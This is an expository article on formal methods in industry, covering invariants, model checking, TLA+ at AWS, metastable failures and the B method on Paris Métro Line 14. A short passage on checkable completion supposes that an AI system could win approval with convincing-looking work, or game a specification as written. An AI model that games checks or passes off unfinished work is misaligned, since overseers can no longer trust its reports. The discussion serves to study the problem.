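# Formal specification in industry and tasks whose completion can be checked

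## Specifications, proofs and what it means to check that work is finished

A formal specification states, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, what a system must do, so a machine can check whether a design or program meets it. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, the computer scientist Lamport (2024) traces the idea to a 1967 paper by Robert Floyd on proving things about programs that run once and stop. Lamport extended it in 1977 to programs whose parts run at the same time.

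For a long time, most software engineers thought formal methods required a great deal of work for a very small program. Some industries adopted them anyway, especially railways. *Software is infrastructure*, a 2025 survey, reports that one signalling system is used on more than 100 metro lines. Its makers built it with the B method, a technique for deriving programs from proved models. The European standard for railway software recommends formal methods for the software's most critical functions.

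### Four things to keep apart

Any check of this kind involves a specification, an artefact, environment assumptions and a checker. The artefact is the design or finished program being checked. Environment assumptions are statements about hardware, users, data or other software that are accepted without being checked. The checker determines whether the artefact meets the specification. It is often a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, which is software that people use to write proofs and that checks every step. A small trusted core within the proof assistant, called the proof checker, accepts or rejects the proof.

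A successful check shows that the artefact meets its specification if the assumptions hold. It does not establish whether they do hold, or whether the specification captures what anybody wanted. French railway authorities call a system "certified" if it conforms to its specification, but such a system "may or may not work properly", as Lecomte explains in *Safe and Reliable Metro Platform Screen Doors Control/Command Systems* (2008). They call it "qualified" if it is certified and also works.

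The proof checker is usually the least of the problems, though newcomers tend to worry about it. Finding a proof can take long and clever work, but checking one only means confirming that each step follows from a fixed rule, which computers do very well. *What the Proofs Assume*, by the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the program that controls a computer's hardware on behalf of all the others), makes this point. It advises anyone uneasy about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead.

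### A train door controller

Take a controller for the doors of a train. Two variables describe the state: *speed*, a whole number of kilometres per hour, and *doors*, which is either open or closed. Nobody should be able to fall out of a moving train, so the specification contains an invariant, a statement that must be true in every state the system can reach:

doors = open ⇒ speed = 0

In words, if the doors are open, the train's speed is zero. The train starts at rest with its doors closed, and four operations can change the state. An operation may have a guard, a condition that must be true for it to happen.

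| Operation | Guard | Effect | Must hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| open doors | speed = 0 | doors becomes open | open = open ⇒ speed = 0 |
| accelerate | doors = closed | speed becomes speed + 1 | doors = open ⇒ speed + 1 = 0 |
| close doors | none | doors becomes closed | closed = open ⇒ speed = 0 |
| brake | speed > 0 | speed becomes speed − 1 | doors = open ⇒ speed − 1 = 0 |

The last column is produced mechanically from the invariant, by replacing the changed variable with its new value. Each row yields a proof obligation, which is one of the theorems that somebody must prove before a program counts as meeting its specification. The theorem is that if the invariant and the guard hold before the step, the invariant holds after it.

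For "open doors", we must show that speed is zero, which the guard already requires. For "accelerate", speed + 1 can never be zero, so the invariant holds only if the doors are not open, which the guard also requires. Closing the doors makes the "if" part of the invariant false, so the invariant holds. Braking requires a moving train, so by the invariant the doors are not open beforehand, and braking does not change them. We must also show that the invariant holds in the starting state, which it does because the doors are closed. Since the starting state satisfies the invariant and no step can violate it, it holds after any number of steps in any order.

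Now delete the guard on "accelerate". The obligation becomes: from "doors = open ⇒ speed = 0" alone, show "doors = open ⇒ speed + 1 = 0". Try it with the doors open and speed at zero. The assumption is true and the conclusion amounts to 1 = 0. The values that defeat the proof also give the faulty run:

1. Start: speed 0, doors closed.
2. Open doors: speed 0, doors open.
3. Accelerate: speed 1, doors open.

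Failed proofs also expose omissions in larger models. *Controlling Cars on a Bridge*, a textbook chapter on Event-B (a modelling language that grew out of B), develops a controller for the traffic lights on a one-way bridge to an island with room for a limited number of cars. The initial model has two events, a car entering and a car leaving, both without guards. Two of its four proof obligations fail, and in each case the missing hypothesis is the guard that the event needed. Later, two more failures show that the model allows both lights to be green at once. The requirements document had left out the obvious requirement that forbids this.

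### Testing, model checking and proof

Suppose the guard on "accelerate" is missing and nobody has noticed. Testing means running the controller on chosen sequences of operations. Ten thousand ordinary journeys (close, accelerate, brake, open) will all pass, because none tries to accelerate with the doors open. A tester who tries that will find the fault at once, and with only two variables the case is easy to think of. When many processes run side by side, a tester cannot think of every case. Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) points out that the number of possible execution sequences is so large that exhaustive testing is impossible.

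Model checking automatically explores every reachable state of a finite model, looking for one that violates a stated property. Capping the speed at 80 makes the door model finite. There are then 81 speeds and two door positions, or 162 combinations, of which the guarded controller can reach 82: doors closed at any speed, and doors open at rest. A model checker visits all 82 and finds no violation. Without the guard, it finds a state two steps from the start in which the train is moving with its doors open, and it prints those steps, even if nobody anticipated the case.

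Checking a specification can reveal problems that careful engineers have missed. Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA+* quotes Cheng Huang, an engineering manager at Microsoft, whose team had a data structure that had passed code review and many days of stress testing. The team modelled it in TLA+, Lamport's specification language, mainly for practice, and the model checker reported a violation.

A model checker's result covers only the finite model, though, and finite models grow quickly. If the train has eight doors that open separately, the 162 combinations become 20,736. The proof in the previous section needed no cap on speed. It covers infinitely many states in a few lines because it applies to an arbitrary step, without listing the states. But somebody has to find the argument, and in a real system that means finding an invariant strong enough to support it, which is often the hardest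 part.

### What the controller cannot see

So far the controller has had access to the train's true speed. A real controller relies on a sensor, whose reading lags behind the true speed. We replace *speed* in the guard with *reading*, so that the doors may open when *reading* = 0.

The new description is supposed to be a refinement of the old one, meaning that the old description provably allows every behaviour of the new, more detailed one. Part of the proof is to show that whenever the detailed operation can happen, the abstract one can too. For "open doors", this requires reading = 0 to imply speed = 0, which it does not. For example, the train can start at rest with its doors closed and the sensor at zero, then accelerate to 1 km/h. If someone presses the button before the sensor catches up, the doors open while the train is moving, even though every step obeyed its guard.

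Repairing this takes a change to the controller and a new assumption about the world:

- **Controller:** open the doors only if the reading is zero and more than half a second has passed since the last "accelerate".
- **Environment:** the reading is always the speed the train had at some moment within the last half second.

The proof now works. The train's speed was zero at some moment in the last half second. The train has not accelerated since, and nothing else raises its speed, so its speed is still zero. The earlier counterexample returns if the waiting time is removed, and without the assumption, a sensor stuck at zero will open the doors at 80 km/h.

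"Nothing else raises its speed" was also an environment assumption. The two-variable model contained it from the start, because "accelerate" was the only operation that increased speed. If a train stops on a slope and then rolls, the assumption is false, and the doors would open while the train was moving even though the proof was still valid.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the general form of the argument as E, S ⊢ R: from the properties of the environment E and the specification S, one can deduce the requirement R. R is about the world, in this case the true speed and the doors. S mentions only what the machine can sense or control, such as the reading, the clock and the door motor. Jackson's own example is a lift. The floor sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts a further 8 inches once the motor is off. A machine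 that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch short of the floor. The rule for the machine mentions neither distance, and it is a good rule only because both are true. (Jackson keeps the word "specification" for S. Users of TLA+ apply it to R as well, and treat the two as different levels of abstraction.)

The platform doors that Lecomte describes are a real version of the same problem. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, wanted screen doors on Line 13 without modifying the trains, so the controller had to work out from sensors on the platform that a train had arrived, stopped and opened its own doors. The company ClearSy modelled the controller in B, in 3,500 lines with about 1,000 proof obligations. The prover handled 90 per cent of these automatically, and the engineers finished the rest in two days. But the model described only how the sensors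 behave when nothing disturbs them. Disturbances went into a separate 300-page safety case, with its own mathematical model and estimates of how often each kind would occur. An eight-month trial with around 96,000 trains then checked those estimates, and they held up. If they had been bad enough, ClearSy would have had to redesign the controller even though all the proofs were correct.

### Safety and liveness

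A controller that never opens the doors satisfies the door invariant. This is the simplest case of specification gaming, which means satisfying a specification as written without achieving its purpose.

The invariant is a safety property, a statement that nothing bad happens. Passengers also want a liveness property, a statement that something good eventually happens. In this case, whenever the train is standing at a platform and someone asks for the doors to open, they open. Lamport drew the distinction in the 1977 paper, and Alpern and Schneider made it precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences.

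- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. The bad thing happened at an identifiable point and cannot be undone.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning, whatever it contains, has some continuation in P. It is never too late.

They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a specification needs no third kind.

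The difference between safety and liveness matters when checking a system by watching it. If a safety property fails, an observer can point to the moment it failed. If the doors have not opened yet, they may still open in the next minute, and no finite amount of watching can prove that they never will. A proof or a model checker can show this from the design. Another remedy is to set a deadline. Lamport's tutorial *Liveness* points out that even "within a billion years" turns a liveness property into a safety property. A deadline such as "within five seconds of the request" does the same and is more useful. RATP instead required the Line 13 doors to open 9,999 times out of 10,000 when a valid train stood there opening its own. Whether the doors met that target had to be measured, since no proof about the controller alone could have established it.

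### Work with a checkable end

A programmer might be told to write a door controller that preserves the invariant and opens the doors within five seconds of a valid request, under a stated list of assumptions about the sensors and the motor. This job has checkable completion, meaning that a fixed procedure can confirm its finished state without a fresh judgment of the work. If the programmer were instead told to make the doors feel prompt and reassuring, the work would stop when somebody was satisfied, though another person, or the same person on a different day, might have asked for more.

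A task is specifiable if someone can write a formal specification that captures what people want from it. "Prompt" is perhaps specifiable, once someone picks a number. "Reassuring" probably is not, and a measurable substitute, such as the volume of the door chime, would invite gaming. "These 400 tests pass" falls in between. It can be checked, but it is a much weaker specification than it looks because it constrains the program only in those 400 cases.

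The traditional standard for a program that should deliver a result and halt is total correctness. Alpern and Schneider break this down into partial correctness (the program never stops with a wrong answer) and termination (it stops). Anyone handing out bounded work wants both, since a worker could meet the first condition by never handing anything in and the second by handing in bad work.

Checkable completion matters particularly to people who want AI systems to do bounded jobs, meaning jobs with a definite scope and end. When a task ends with a person's approval, an AI system can get that approval by doing the work or by producing something that looks convincing, and the person can tell which only by going through the work again. This becomes impossible once the work arrives faster than anyone can read it. A proof checker applies the same test to proofs from a trusted engineer and from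 an untrusted system, and once it accepts a proof, there is nothing left in the task to pursue. People must still use judgement in writing the specification and the assumptions. Mistakes there become more serious, because a capable worker aiming only to pass the check will find solutions such as a controller that meets its specification by never opening its doors. The check on the program also does not cover anything else the system did while writing it.

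### How far the check reaches

Industrial projects differ in what they count as the artefact to be checked. Since 2011, engineers at Amazon Web Services have written critical designs in TLA+ and model-checked them. The model checking covers only the design. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues write in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) that "we do not know" whether the running code implements the design correctly.

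On Line 14 of the Paris Métro, a driverless line that opened in October 1998, the check also covered code derived from a model. Engineers wrote the safety-critical software as B models, proved them, and translated them into the programming language Ada. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) puts the Ada code at 86,000 lines.

The developers of seL4 wrote their kernel by hand in C and then proved its functional correctness, meaning that it does exactly what its specification allows for all inputs (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2009). They assumed that the compiler, assembly code and hardware were correct.

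## Checking a design before the code is written: TLA+ at Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing and storage, and its customers expect it never to lose their data. By 2013 its storage service S3 held two trillion objects and regularly handled 1.1 million requests a second. At that rate, an error that occurs once in a billion requests occurs about every fifteen minutes.

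AWS already relied on design reviews, code reviews, stress tests and fault injection, in which testers cause failures on purpose. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reports that subtle bugs still got through, and that some of the most dangerous were errors in the design. The programmers had faithfully implemented a design that mishandled some rare combination of events. Testing the code had proved inadequate for finding these errors. AWS's services could recover automatically from many kinds of bug, but not from one that had already destroyed a customer's data. So the engineers looked for a way to check the design.

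### The procedure

Engineers usually design for the case in which nothing fails. Then they ask what might go wrong, and add protections for whatever they can think of. Newcombe and colleagues started from what needs to go right:

1. State the properties the system must have. A safety property might be that all committed data is present and correct at all times. A liveness property might be that every request eventually gets a response.
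2. Describe the design in a few hundred lines, along with everything it relies on, such as "a process that has not restarted still has its local state".
3. Describe every event the environment can produce and what it does. The list includes network and disk errors, crashes and restarts, the loss of a whole data centre, and actions by human operators.
4. Run TLC, the TLA+ model checker, which tries these events in every order and combination that the finite model allows.
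5. If TLC finds a violation, change the design and run it again.

When a model treats a crash as an ordinary event, the crash can happen at any moment, so engineers don't have to guess which moments are dangerous. The engineers wrote their models in TLA+ or in PlusCal, a language closer to ordinary programming that a tool translates into TLA+. Later, they usually wrote a prose design first and then gradually turned parts of it into TLA+. Sometimes this taught them what they needed to know before they ran the model checker.

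### How large the search is

Suppose two processes share a counter that starts at zero. Each process adds one to it by reading the counter and then writing back the value it read plus one, so the counter should end at 2. Call the steps R1, W1, R2 and W2. Each process must read before it writes, which leaves six possible orders, or interleavings:

| Interleaving | Final value |
|---|---|
| R1, W1, R2, W2 | 2 |
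| R2, W2, R1, W1 | 2 |
| R1, R2, W1, W2 | 1 |
| R1, R2, W2, W1 | 1 |
| R2, R1, W1, W2 | 1 |
| R2, R1, W2, W1 | 1 |

In four of the six orderings, both processes read 0 before either one writes, so both write 1 and one update is lost. A design document that describes this only as "each process increments the counter" hides the problem, because it doesn't specify whether anything can happen between the read and the write. Newcombe and colleagues complain that conventional design documents often omit this detail.

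A stress test can miss the four faulty orders out of six because the orders are not equally likely. If the read and the write are a microsecond apart, the test might run for days without the other process acting between them. A model checker checks the rare orders as thoroughly as the common ones.

The number of orders in which processes can take their steps grows very quickly. Two processes with *n* steps each have (2*n*)! / (*n*!)² interleavings, which is 184,756 for ten steps each. A third process with ten steps raises this to about 5.6 trillion, even without crashes or lost messages. TLC has less to check than this because it keeps track of states, and many orders pass through the same state. If a state recorded only how far each of the two ten-step processes had got, there would be 11 × 11 = 121 states. But a real design also has messages in transit and data on disks, which multiply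 the number of states, so engineers have to keep their models small.

### What the engineers found

By 2014, seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems. Newcombe and colleagues published details for some of the more complex ones:

| System | Component | Specification (lines) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Fault-tolerant network algorithm | 804, PlusCal | 2 bugs, then more in proposed optimisations |
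| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645, PlusCal | 1 bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939, TLA+ | 3 bugs, some needing traces of 35 steps |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102, PlusCal | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223, PlusCal | More confidence; missed a liveness bug because nobody checked liveness |
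| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318, TLA+ | 1 bug; confirmed an aggressive optimisation |

That is ten bugs from 3,031 lines of specification, leaving aside the ones in later fixes and optimisations.

DynamoDB, which launched in January 2012, keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Tim Rath, who created its replication and fault-tolerance mechanisms, had tested the production code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He had also stress-tested it on real hardware and written detailed informal proofs, which did find several bugs in early versions. Then he learned TLA+ and wrote a specification, all in a couple of weeks, and ran TLC on a cluster of ten eight-core machines. A small, complicated part of the algorithm passed. When he moved on to the wider algorithm, TLC found a sequence of failures and recoveries that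 could lose data. The shortest version of it had 35 steps. (So in the best-known case, the design check came after much of the code existed. Rath said that he would have used TLA+ from the start had he known about it.)

One of the S3 cases is a good argument for rerunning the check after every repair. Bogdan Munteanu first specified an algorithm with a known bug, which had slipped through several reviews and come to light only after months of testing. Munteanu spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the specification, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. When Munteanu added a fix that the team had already designed and reviewed, TLC reached the same problem by a different route. A stronger fix passed the check. Lamport collected a similar story from outside Amazon, told by Jason Gustafson, who modelled the replication protocol of the messaging system Kafka. Gustafson found four cases that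 could have lost data, and his first attempt at a fix also had a subtle bug.

The S3 story also shows that testing may already have caught a bug that the table lists as "found". The redistribution entry appears to be Munteanu's case, in which months of testing had already exposed the bug. TLA+ found it in less time and also showed that the fix did not work.

The engineers also used their models to try out changes they would otherwise have thought too risky, such as removing locks or weakening the rules on message order. In a later example, engineers modelled the commit protocol of Aurora, an AWS database, and found how to reduce a distributed commit from two network round trips to one and a half.

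### How far to trust the account

Newcombe and colleagues were all Amazon employees describing their own work. They name no project where someone tried TLA+ and gave up, and they do not compare its results with what extra testing would have found in the same number of weeks. Rath, who is well placed to judge, was convinced that more conventional work would not have caught the data-loss bug, but this is still his opinion.

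Some of the evidence is stronger because the bugs were confirmed independently. Newcombe and a colleague, Michael Deardeuff, separately wrote specifications of the same algorithm in quite different styles, and both found the same critical bug. Lamport's collection of industrial reports also consists mostly of engineers describing their own successes, but in two cases someone else confirmed the bug. A Microsoft team modelling the memory protocol of the Xbox 360 reported a flaw to IBM, which replied that it could not happen. A couple of weeks later, IBM conceded that the bug was real and that its tests would have missed it. David Turner found a bug in the search engine Elasticsearch by modelling it in TLA+, before any user had reported it. The developers fixed it in the next version, and a user still running the old version later hit the same bug.

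The claim about learning time needs the most qualification. Newcombe and colleagues wrote that engineers at every level got useful results from TLA+ in two to three weeks. Brooker and Desai (2025), in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, wrote that as its use spread, many engineers struggled to learn it and become productive. Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023), in *TLA+ at AWS*, counted more than 100 TLA+ models in the company's code but called their use sporadic. Typically, an engineer with a hard problem would learn the language, fix the design and move on. They wondered whether the stories of quick learning reflected survival bias. I think this is probably too mild, since people who learn a difficult tool in their spare time because they badly need it are not representative of all engineers.

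### What "done" meant

When TLC finds no errors, that result covers only the finite model it searched. A model with three servers will not reveal a bug that needs four. The DynamoDB team believed the system it modeled was large enough to give very high confidence. Proofs would remove this limit, but the AWS teams relied on model checking. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can write such proofs in TLA+.

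TLC also checks only the properties it is given. The lock manager's data structure passed despite a liveness bug because the specification included only safety properties. A model doesn't cover the machinery around the system it describes. The DynamoDB outage of October 2025, for example, began in the automation that manages the service's network addresses.

The engineers knew that the code might not match the design. Newcombe and colleagues argued that checking the design was still worthwhile, because a coding mistake is very unlikely to cancel out a design mistake. Programmers working from a broken design will believe their code is right because it matches the design. Checking the design also helped the engineers find strong invariants, parts of which they could put into the program as assertions, conditions that the program tests as it runs.

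Someone who asks for a design in which TLC finds no violation of specified properties, with three servers and up to two crashes, can check whether the task is complete. Building a database that does not lose data is a much larger task, and a model that passes this check is only the first stage.

### Slowdowns that sustain themselves

The engineers could not usefully specify one kind of problem, which includes the retry storm. A retry storm can start when a server pauses for a moment and its clients time out and resend their requests. The repeats add to the load, which slows the server further and causes more repeats. Brooker (2021) describes the result as a system that completes plenty of work, none of it useful, because the clients have stopped waiting for the answers. Retry storms are the standard example of a metastable failure, in which a system stays in a bad state after the cause has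 gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) attributes 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to metastable failures.

A retry storm can occur even when a server normally runs well below its limit. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. A client waits five seconds for an answer and retries up to five times. The researchers simulated a surge of 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned the rate to 5. When the queue had room for 150 requests, the server was still stuck when the simulation ended half an hour later, but it recovered when the queue had room for only 35.

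A full queue of 150 requests takes fifteen seconds to clear, so a request that joins the back times out long before the server reaches it. An engineer who chose that length to be safe would have caused these timeouts. A full queue of 35 clears in three and a half seconds, which is within the clients' timeout.

The properties in the earlier steps do not rule this out, because the system has not lost any data or reached a deadlock, and it does eventually make progress. TLA+ can express a deadline, such as "every response arrives within one second". But to show that a design meets it, the engineers would have had to assume that disks, operating systems and networks always respond within fixed times, which AWS's do not guarantee. A deadline was also not quite what they wanted, because they counted a long slow spell as an error but not a very brief one. In 2014 they knew of no feasible way to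 model a real system so that tools could predict such behaviour.

That is now partly out of date. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, describe a server by two numbers, the requests in the system and the requests waiting to be retried, which change at random at known average rates. Let S be the set of all states, and let D be a small set of them, such as "queue empty" and "queue full". For a state x in D, let *a*(x) be the probability that the system, starting from x, reaches a different state in D before it returns to x. For a state y outside D, let *b*(y) be the probability that it reaches D before it returns to y. The system is metastable with respect to D if

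|S| × (largest *a*) / (smallest *b*) ≤ ρ, for some ρ much smaller than 1.

In words, the system soon enters one of the states in D and then takes a very long time to move to another. This is a statement about probabilities across all executions, unlike a safety or liveness property, which a single execution satisfies or violates.

Alvaro and colleagues' tool takes milliseconds to map the dangerous queue lengths, and they report reproducing metastable problems at a large cloud company in hours instead of weeks. But the model loses a lot of detail by averaging, and Isaacs and colleagues think its predictions have little practical value until a stress test on the real service confirms them.

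In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace these failures to loops of components in which each component stabilizes itself by destabilizing another. In their version of the retry storm, the fix is for the server to handle new requests before retries. They can also prove that a design recovers from any disturbance of a specified kind. It is therefore becoming possible to specify that a system recovers after a surge, provided that someone can describe the surge. But the researchers say that engineers still lack tools for these failures comparable to the ones they have for deadlocks.

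### Connecting the design to the running code

AWS has made more progress on the gap between design and code. The gap is hard to close partly because code changes constantly, while a TLA+ model tends to stay as its author left it. Brooker and Desai describe several tools that AWS uses to address this. They too are reporting on their own company's work, and Desai is one of the creators of P, the first of these tools.

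P describes a system as a set of state machines that send each other messages, which is how many Amazon programmers already think about their services. P's *Case Studies* trace it back to Microsoft, where the Windows 8 team used it for USB drivers. AWS has developed it since 2019. The S3 team used P when it changed the service so that a read always returns the latest write, a change that launched in December 2020. By checking the model, the team removed several design bugs early. A newer addition to P lets users prove properties of a design as well as model-check it, but they must supply the assumptions and an invariant strong enough for the proof.

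Service teams kept asking how to connect these design specifications to the code they ship, and in 2023 AWS built PObserve to help. According to the P documentation, PObserve checks the logs a service already produces, in testing or in production, against a P specification. A parser turns the logs into timestamped events, and the tool sorts them into a single sequence and flags anything the specification forbids. *Specula* (2026) uses a related comparison for AI-written TLA+ models of open-source systems.

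PObserve checks the real program, but only the executions that have happened, and only as far as the logs record them. In production, it may find a violation after the damage is done, so it lacks the model checker's main advantage, which was finding the 35-step case before a customer encountered it.

#### ShardStore

The engineers of ShardStore, a storage program for S3, tried to recover some of that advantage by generating the rare cases themselves. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes the simple reference models they wrote to serve as the specification. One model, for instance, uses an ordinary in-memory table in place of the program's elaborate data structure spread across a disk. The models total 450 lines, compared with 44,048 for the program.

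A test harness generates a random sequence of operations, runs it on both the program and the model, and compares the results after every step. Some sequences include crashes, and the model allows the program to lose recent data in a crash if it had not yet confirmed that data as saved. The team routinely ran tens of millions of sequences before each release. For operations that run at the same time, they used one tool that tries every interleaving of small pieces of code and another that tries a random sample of interleavings for larger pieces. Even a small test of the whole system had tens of thousands of steps to interleave, far too many to try every order.

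These checks stopped 16 bugs from reaching production. One of them could occur only when a piece of data was just long enough to spill onto a second disk page, a crash lost only that second page, and the last bytes of a random identifier happened to match the marker for the start of a record. The program could then later lose a different piece of data that it had confirmed as saved. Few people would think to test that combination. Two of the 16 bugs were in the reference models, which shows that people make mistakes in specifications too.

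Bornholt and colleagues say that passing shows only that the checks could not find a bug, which is a weaker result than TLC gives on a small model. They know of one bug that the checks should have caught but that a human reviewer found instead. The checks missed it because all the tests used a very large cache, so they rarely reached the code that runs when something is missing from the cache. The team also had no effective way to automate tests that combined crashes with simultaneous operations, and left performance to other methods. In exchange, ordinary engineers could keep the checks up to date. Experts led the initial work for nine months, but by the time of the paper, people with no background in formal methods had been the last to edit 18 per cent of the test-harness code.

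#### Proofs about code

AWS uses proof mostly for code that security depends on. Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what, has one implementation in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs. The team proved that this version has a range of security properties. The proof does not cover the separate Rust version that customers run, which the team tests by comparing its answers with the Dafny version's.

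Engineers used Kani, a tool that verifies Rust code directly, on Firecracker, which runs customers' virtual machines. They proved key properties of the boundary between a virtual machine, which might be hostile, and the computer it runs on.

AWS went much further in 2026 with the Nitro Isolation Engine, the part of its newer servers that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi reports proofs that the code never deviates from its specification and that no unauthorised party can read or alter a virtual machine's private data. The proofs cover the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. In the announcement *Nitro Isolation Engine*, the developers say their models and proofs total around 260,000 lines of Isabelle.

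So for some of its code, AWS's answer is no longer "we don't know." But the engine's developers deliberately kept it small and designed it for proof from the start, whereas Rath had a couple of weeks to work on a database that already existed.

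## Deriving code from a proved model: the B method on Paris Métro Line 14

On Line 14, the supplier, Matra Transport International, proved a model and generated the safety-critical code from it, whereas Amazon's engineers checked their designs and left programmers to write the code. Matra's customer, the operator RATP, insisted on this approach after learning from an earlier system, SACEM, how much testing could miss.

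### SACEM

RATP introduced the SACEM train protection system at the end of the 1980s on line A of the RER, the regional express network. It was meant to cut the interval between trains from two and a half minutes to two without making the line less safe. In *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* (1994), Dehbonei and Mejia, two engineers at the manufacturer GEC-Alsthom, call SACEM the first French signalling system to give software a major safety role.

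In *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, RATP safety manager Bonvoisin (2016) recounts that track trials showed unsafe behaviour after the validation stage had ended. A few software experts then set out to prove the code correct by hand. For each piece of the program, they wrote down what had to be true before and after it ran, and proved that the first condition led to the second. Dmitrieva (2014) reports in *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP* that the proofs found ten unsafe bugs the tests had missed.

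The certification authorities then asked for a check on the "afterwards" statements themselves. The engineers wrote a formal specification of the finished program in B and derived a new set of statements from it, which was more complete than the old one. RATP detected no unsafe behaviour in SACEM over the next 26 years. Valancogne (2012), in *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software*, attributes the railways' early adoption of B to this difficult project and to the money RATP and others then invested in the method.

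Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented B, was one of the SACEM experts. In 1993 RATP paid to turn a manufacturer's in-house tool for B into an industrial product, Atelier B. In 1995 it required Matra to use B for the train protection software of Line 14, then called Météor. Lecomte, whose company ClearSy develops Atelier B, writes in the 2009 version of *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* that the funding began as one man's decision and came to several million euros. RATP ended up with almost more people checking the development process and its documents than the supplier had writing the software.

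### Which software the engineers proved

*Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) describes the three kinds of computer that controlled the line: one for the whole line, one for each section of track and one on each automatic train. Each automatic train regularly reported its position to the computer for its section, which sent back a target, meaning a point that the train must not pass. The line also had to accept trains with drivers, who could override a stop signal, so the section computer had to prevent collisions even though it could not command every train.

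*Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999), the developer's own account, explains that Matra divided the software in two. The computer ran the safety-critical part as a single, uninterruptible sequence of steps, repeated in cycles. Because nothing in it ran in parallel, it had none of the interleavings that made the Amazon designs hard to check. Engineers developed this part in B and wrote the rest by ordinary methods.

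The proved part had to stay safe whatever the unproved part sent it. A bug in the unproved part might delay a train, but it could not cause a collision as long as the proofs and their assumptions were sound. GEC-Alsthom had divided its earlier B systems in much the same way. Dehbonei and Mejia cautioned that they could not tell how well B would suit parallel software, since all their applications fitted this pattern.

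### From requirements to Ada

The work on the safety-critical part went through five steps:

1. Engineers wrote the requirements for each computer in natural language.
2. They turned these into an abstract model in B, which has variables, an invariant and operations. It states what each operation must achieve and leaves open how.
3. They proved that every operation preserves the invariant.
4. They refined the model in stages into a concrete one, with a proof at each stage.
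5. Two independent translators turned the concrete model into Ada.

The most important invariants came from a safety analysis. Dehbonei and Mejia give an example from a system that receives speed limits from equipment on the track:

current speed > maximum allowed speed ⇒ emergency brake = TRUE

A safety team would first state such a rule in words, and the designers would then rewrite it in B.

For an example of step 4, take a much simplified version of the section computer's job. The track ahead is a row of blocks numbered up to *n*, and the train is in block *p*. The abstract model has a set called *occupied*, which contains the number of every block that may have a train in it. Its operation for setting a target is:

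choose any *t* such that *p* ≤ *t* ≤ *n* and no block from *p* + 1 to *t* is in *occupied*

This defines a safe target without settling which one to pick or how to find it. Programming languages of the time generally had no ready-made sets, so the concrete model uses a table, *busy*, with an entry of true or false for each block. A further invariant links the two:

*busy*(*b*) = true ⇔ *b* ∈ *occupied*, for every block *b*

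The concrete operation is a loop:

start with *t* = *p*; while *t* < *n* and *busy*(*t* + 1) = false, add 1 to *t*

The proof obligation is to show that, if the linking invariant holds, the loop stops at a value of *t* that the abstract operation could have chosen. To do this, the engineer finds a statement that is true on every pass of the loop, here that *p* ≤ *t* ≤ *n* and that *busy* is false for every block from *p* + 1 to *t*. At the start *t* = *p*, so there are no such blocks. Each pass adds only block *t* + 1, which the loop has just checked is free. When the loop ends, the linking invariant implies that none of these blocks is in *occupied*, as the abstract operation requires. The loop must end because *n* − *t* falls by one on each pass and cannot go below zero.

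If a programmer had typed *busy*(*t*) instead of *busy*(*t* + 1), this proof would have failed, because the loop would add block *t* + 1 after checking only block *t*. But, like the door controller that never opens its doors, a program that always returned *t* = *p* would pass unless the abstract model required the farthest safe target.

The last stage of refinement uses only constructs that Ada also has, so translation into Ada is mechanical. GEC-Alsthom's rules for B excluded pointers, floating-point numbers and requests for extra memory while the program runs. With two translators, comparing their outputs could reveal a mistake in one unless the other made the same mistake. The proofs did not cover hardware faults. For those, Matra used the Vital Coded Processor, a technique that attaches a check code to each value so that the system can detect a corrupted one.

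### 27,800 lemmas

Behm and colleagues report 115,000 lines of B models and 86,000 lines of Ada. (Boulanger and Gallardo give 150,000 lines of Ada, but their figure includes the data that describe the track and the trains.) The models produced 27,800 proof obligations, which the engineers called lemmas. Atelier B proved about 92 per cent of these automatically. Engineers proved the other 2,254 interactively by guiding the prover.

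If a prover fails to prove a lemma, the lemma may be false, or its proof may be too complicated for the prover to find. Either is a reason to look at the model again. Dehbonei and Mejia treated a lemma that nobody could prove as a sign of a possible error.

Engineers could also help the prover by adding their own rules, but they made mistakes in writing them. A correct rule from later work on the same kind of software shows how easily this can happen. Suppose one table gives every switch in a set *B* the same default position, and a second table, *A*, replaces some entries. The rule is that if *A* lists only switches in *B*, the combined table covers exactly the switches in *B*. Without that condition, the rule is false, because *A* might list a switch that is not in *B*. A prover using the false rule can accept false lemmas as proved.

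Behm and colleagues report that some of the rules added for Line 14 were wrong in this sense. Atelier B had no small proof checker to catch such mistakes, so the rules themselves needed proof. Lecomte reports that RATP's project had a second prover built to check most of the main prover's own rules. A committee proved the rest by hand, and a third, very small prover checked the second. Outside experts also examined the main prover.

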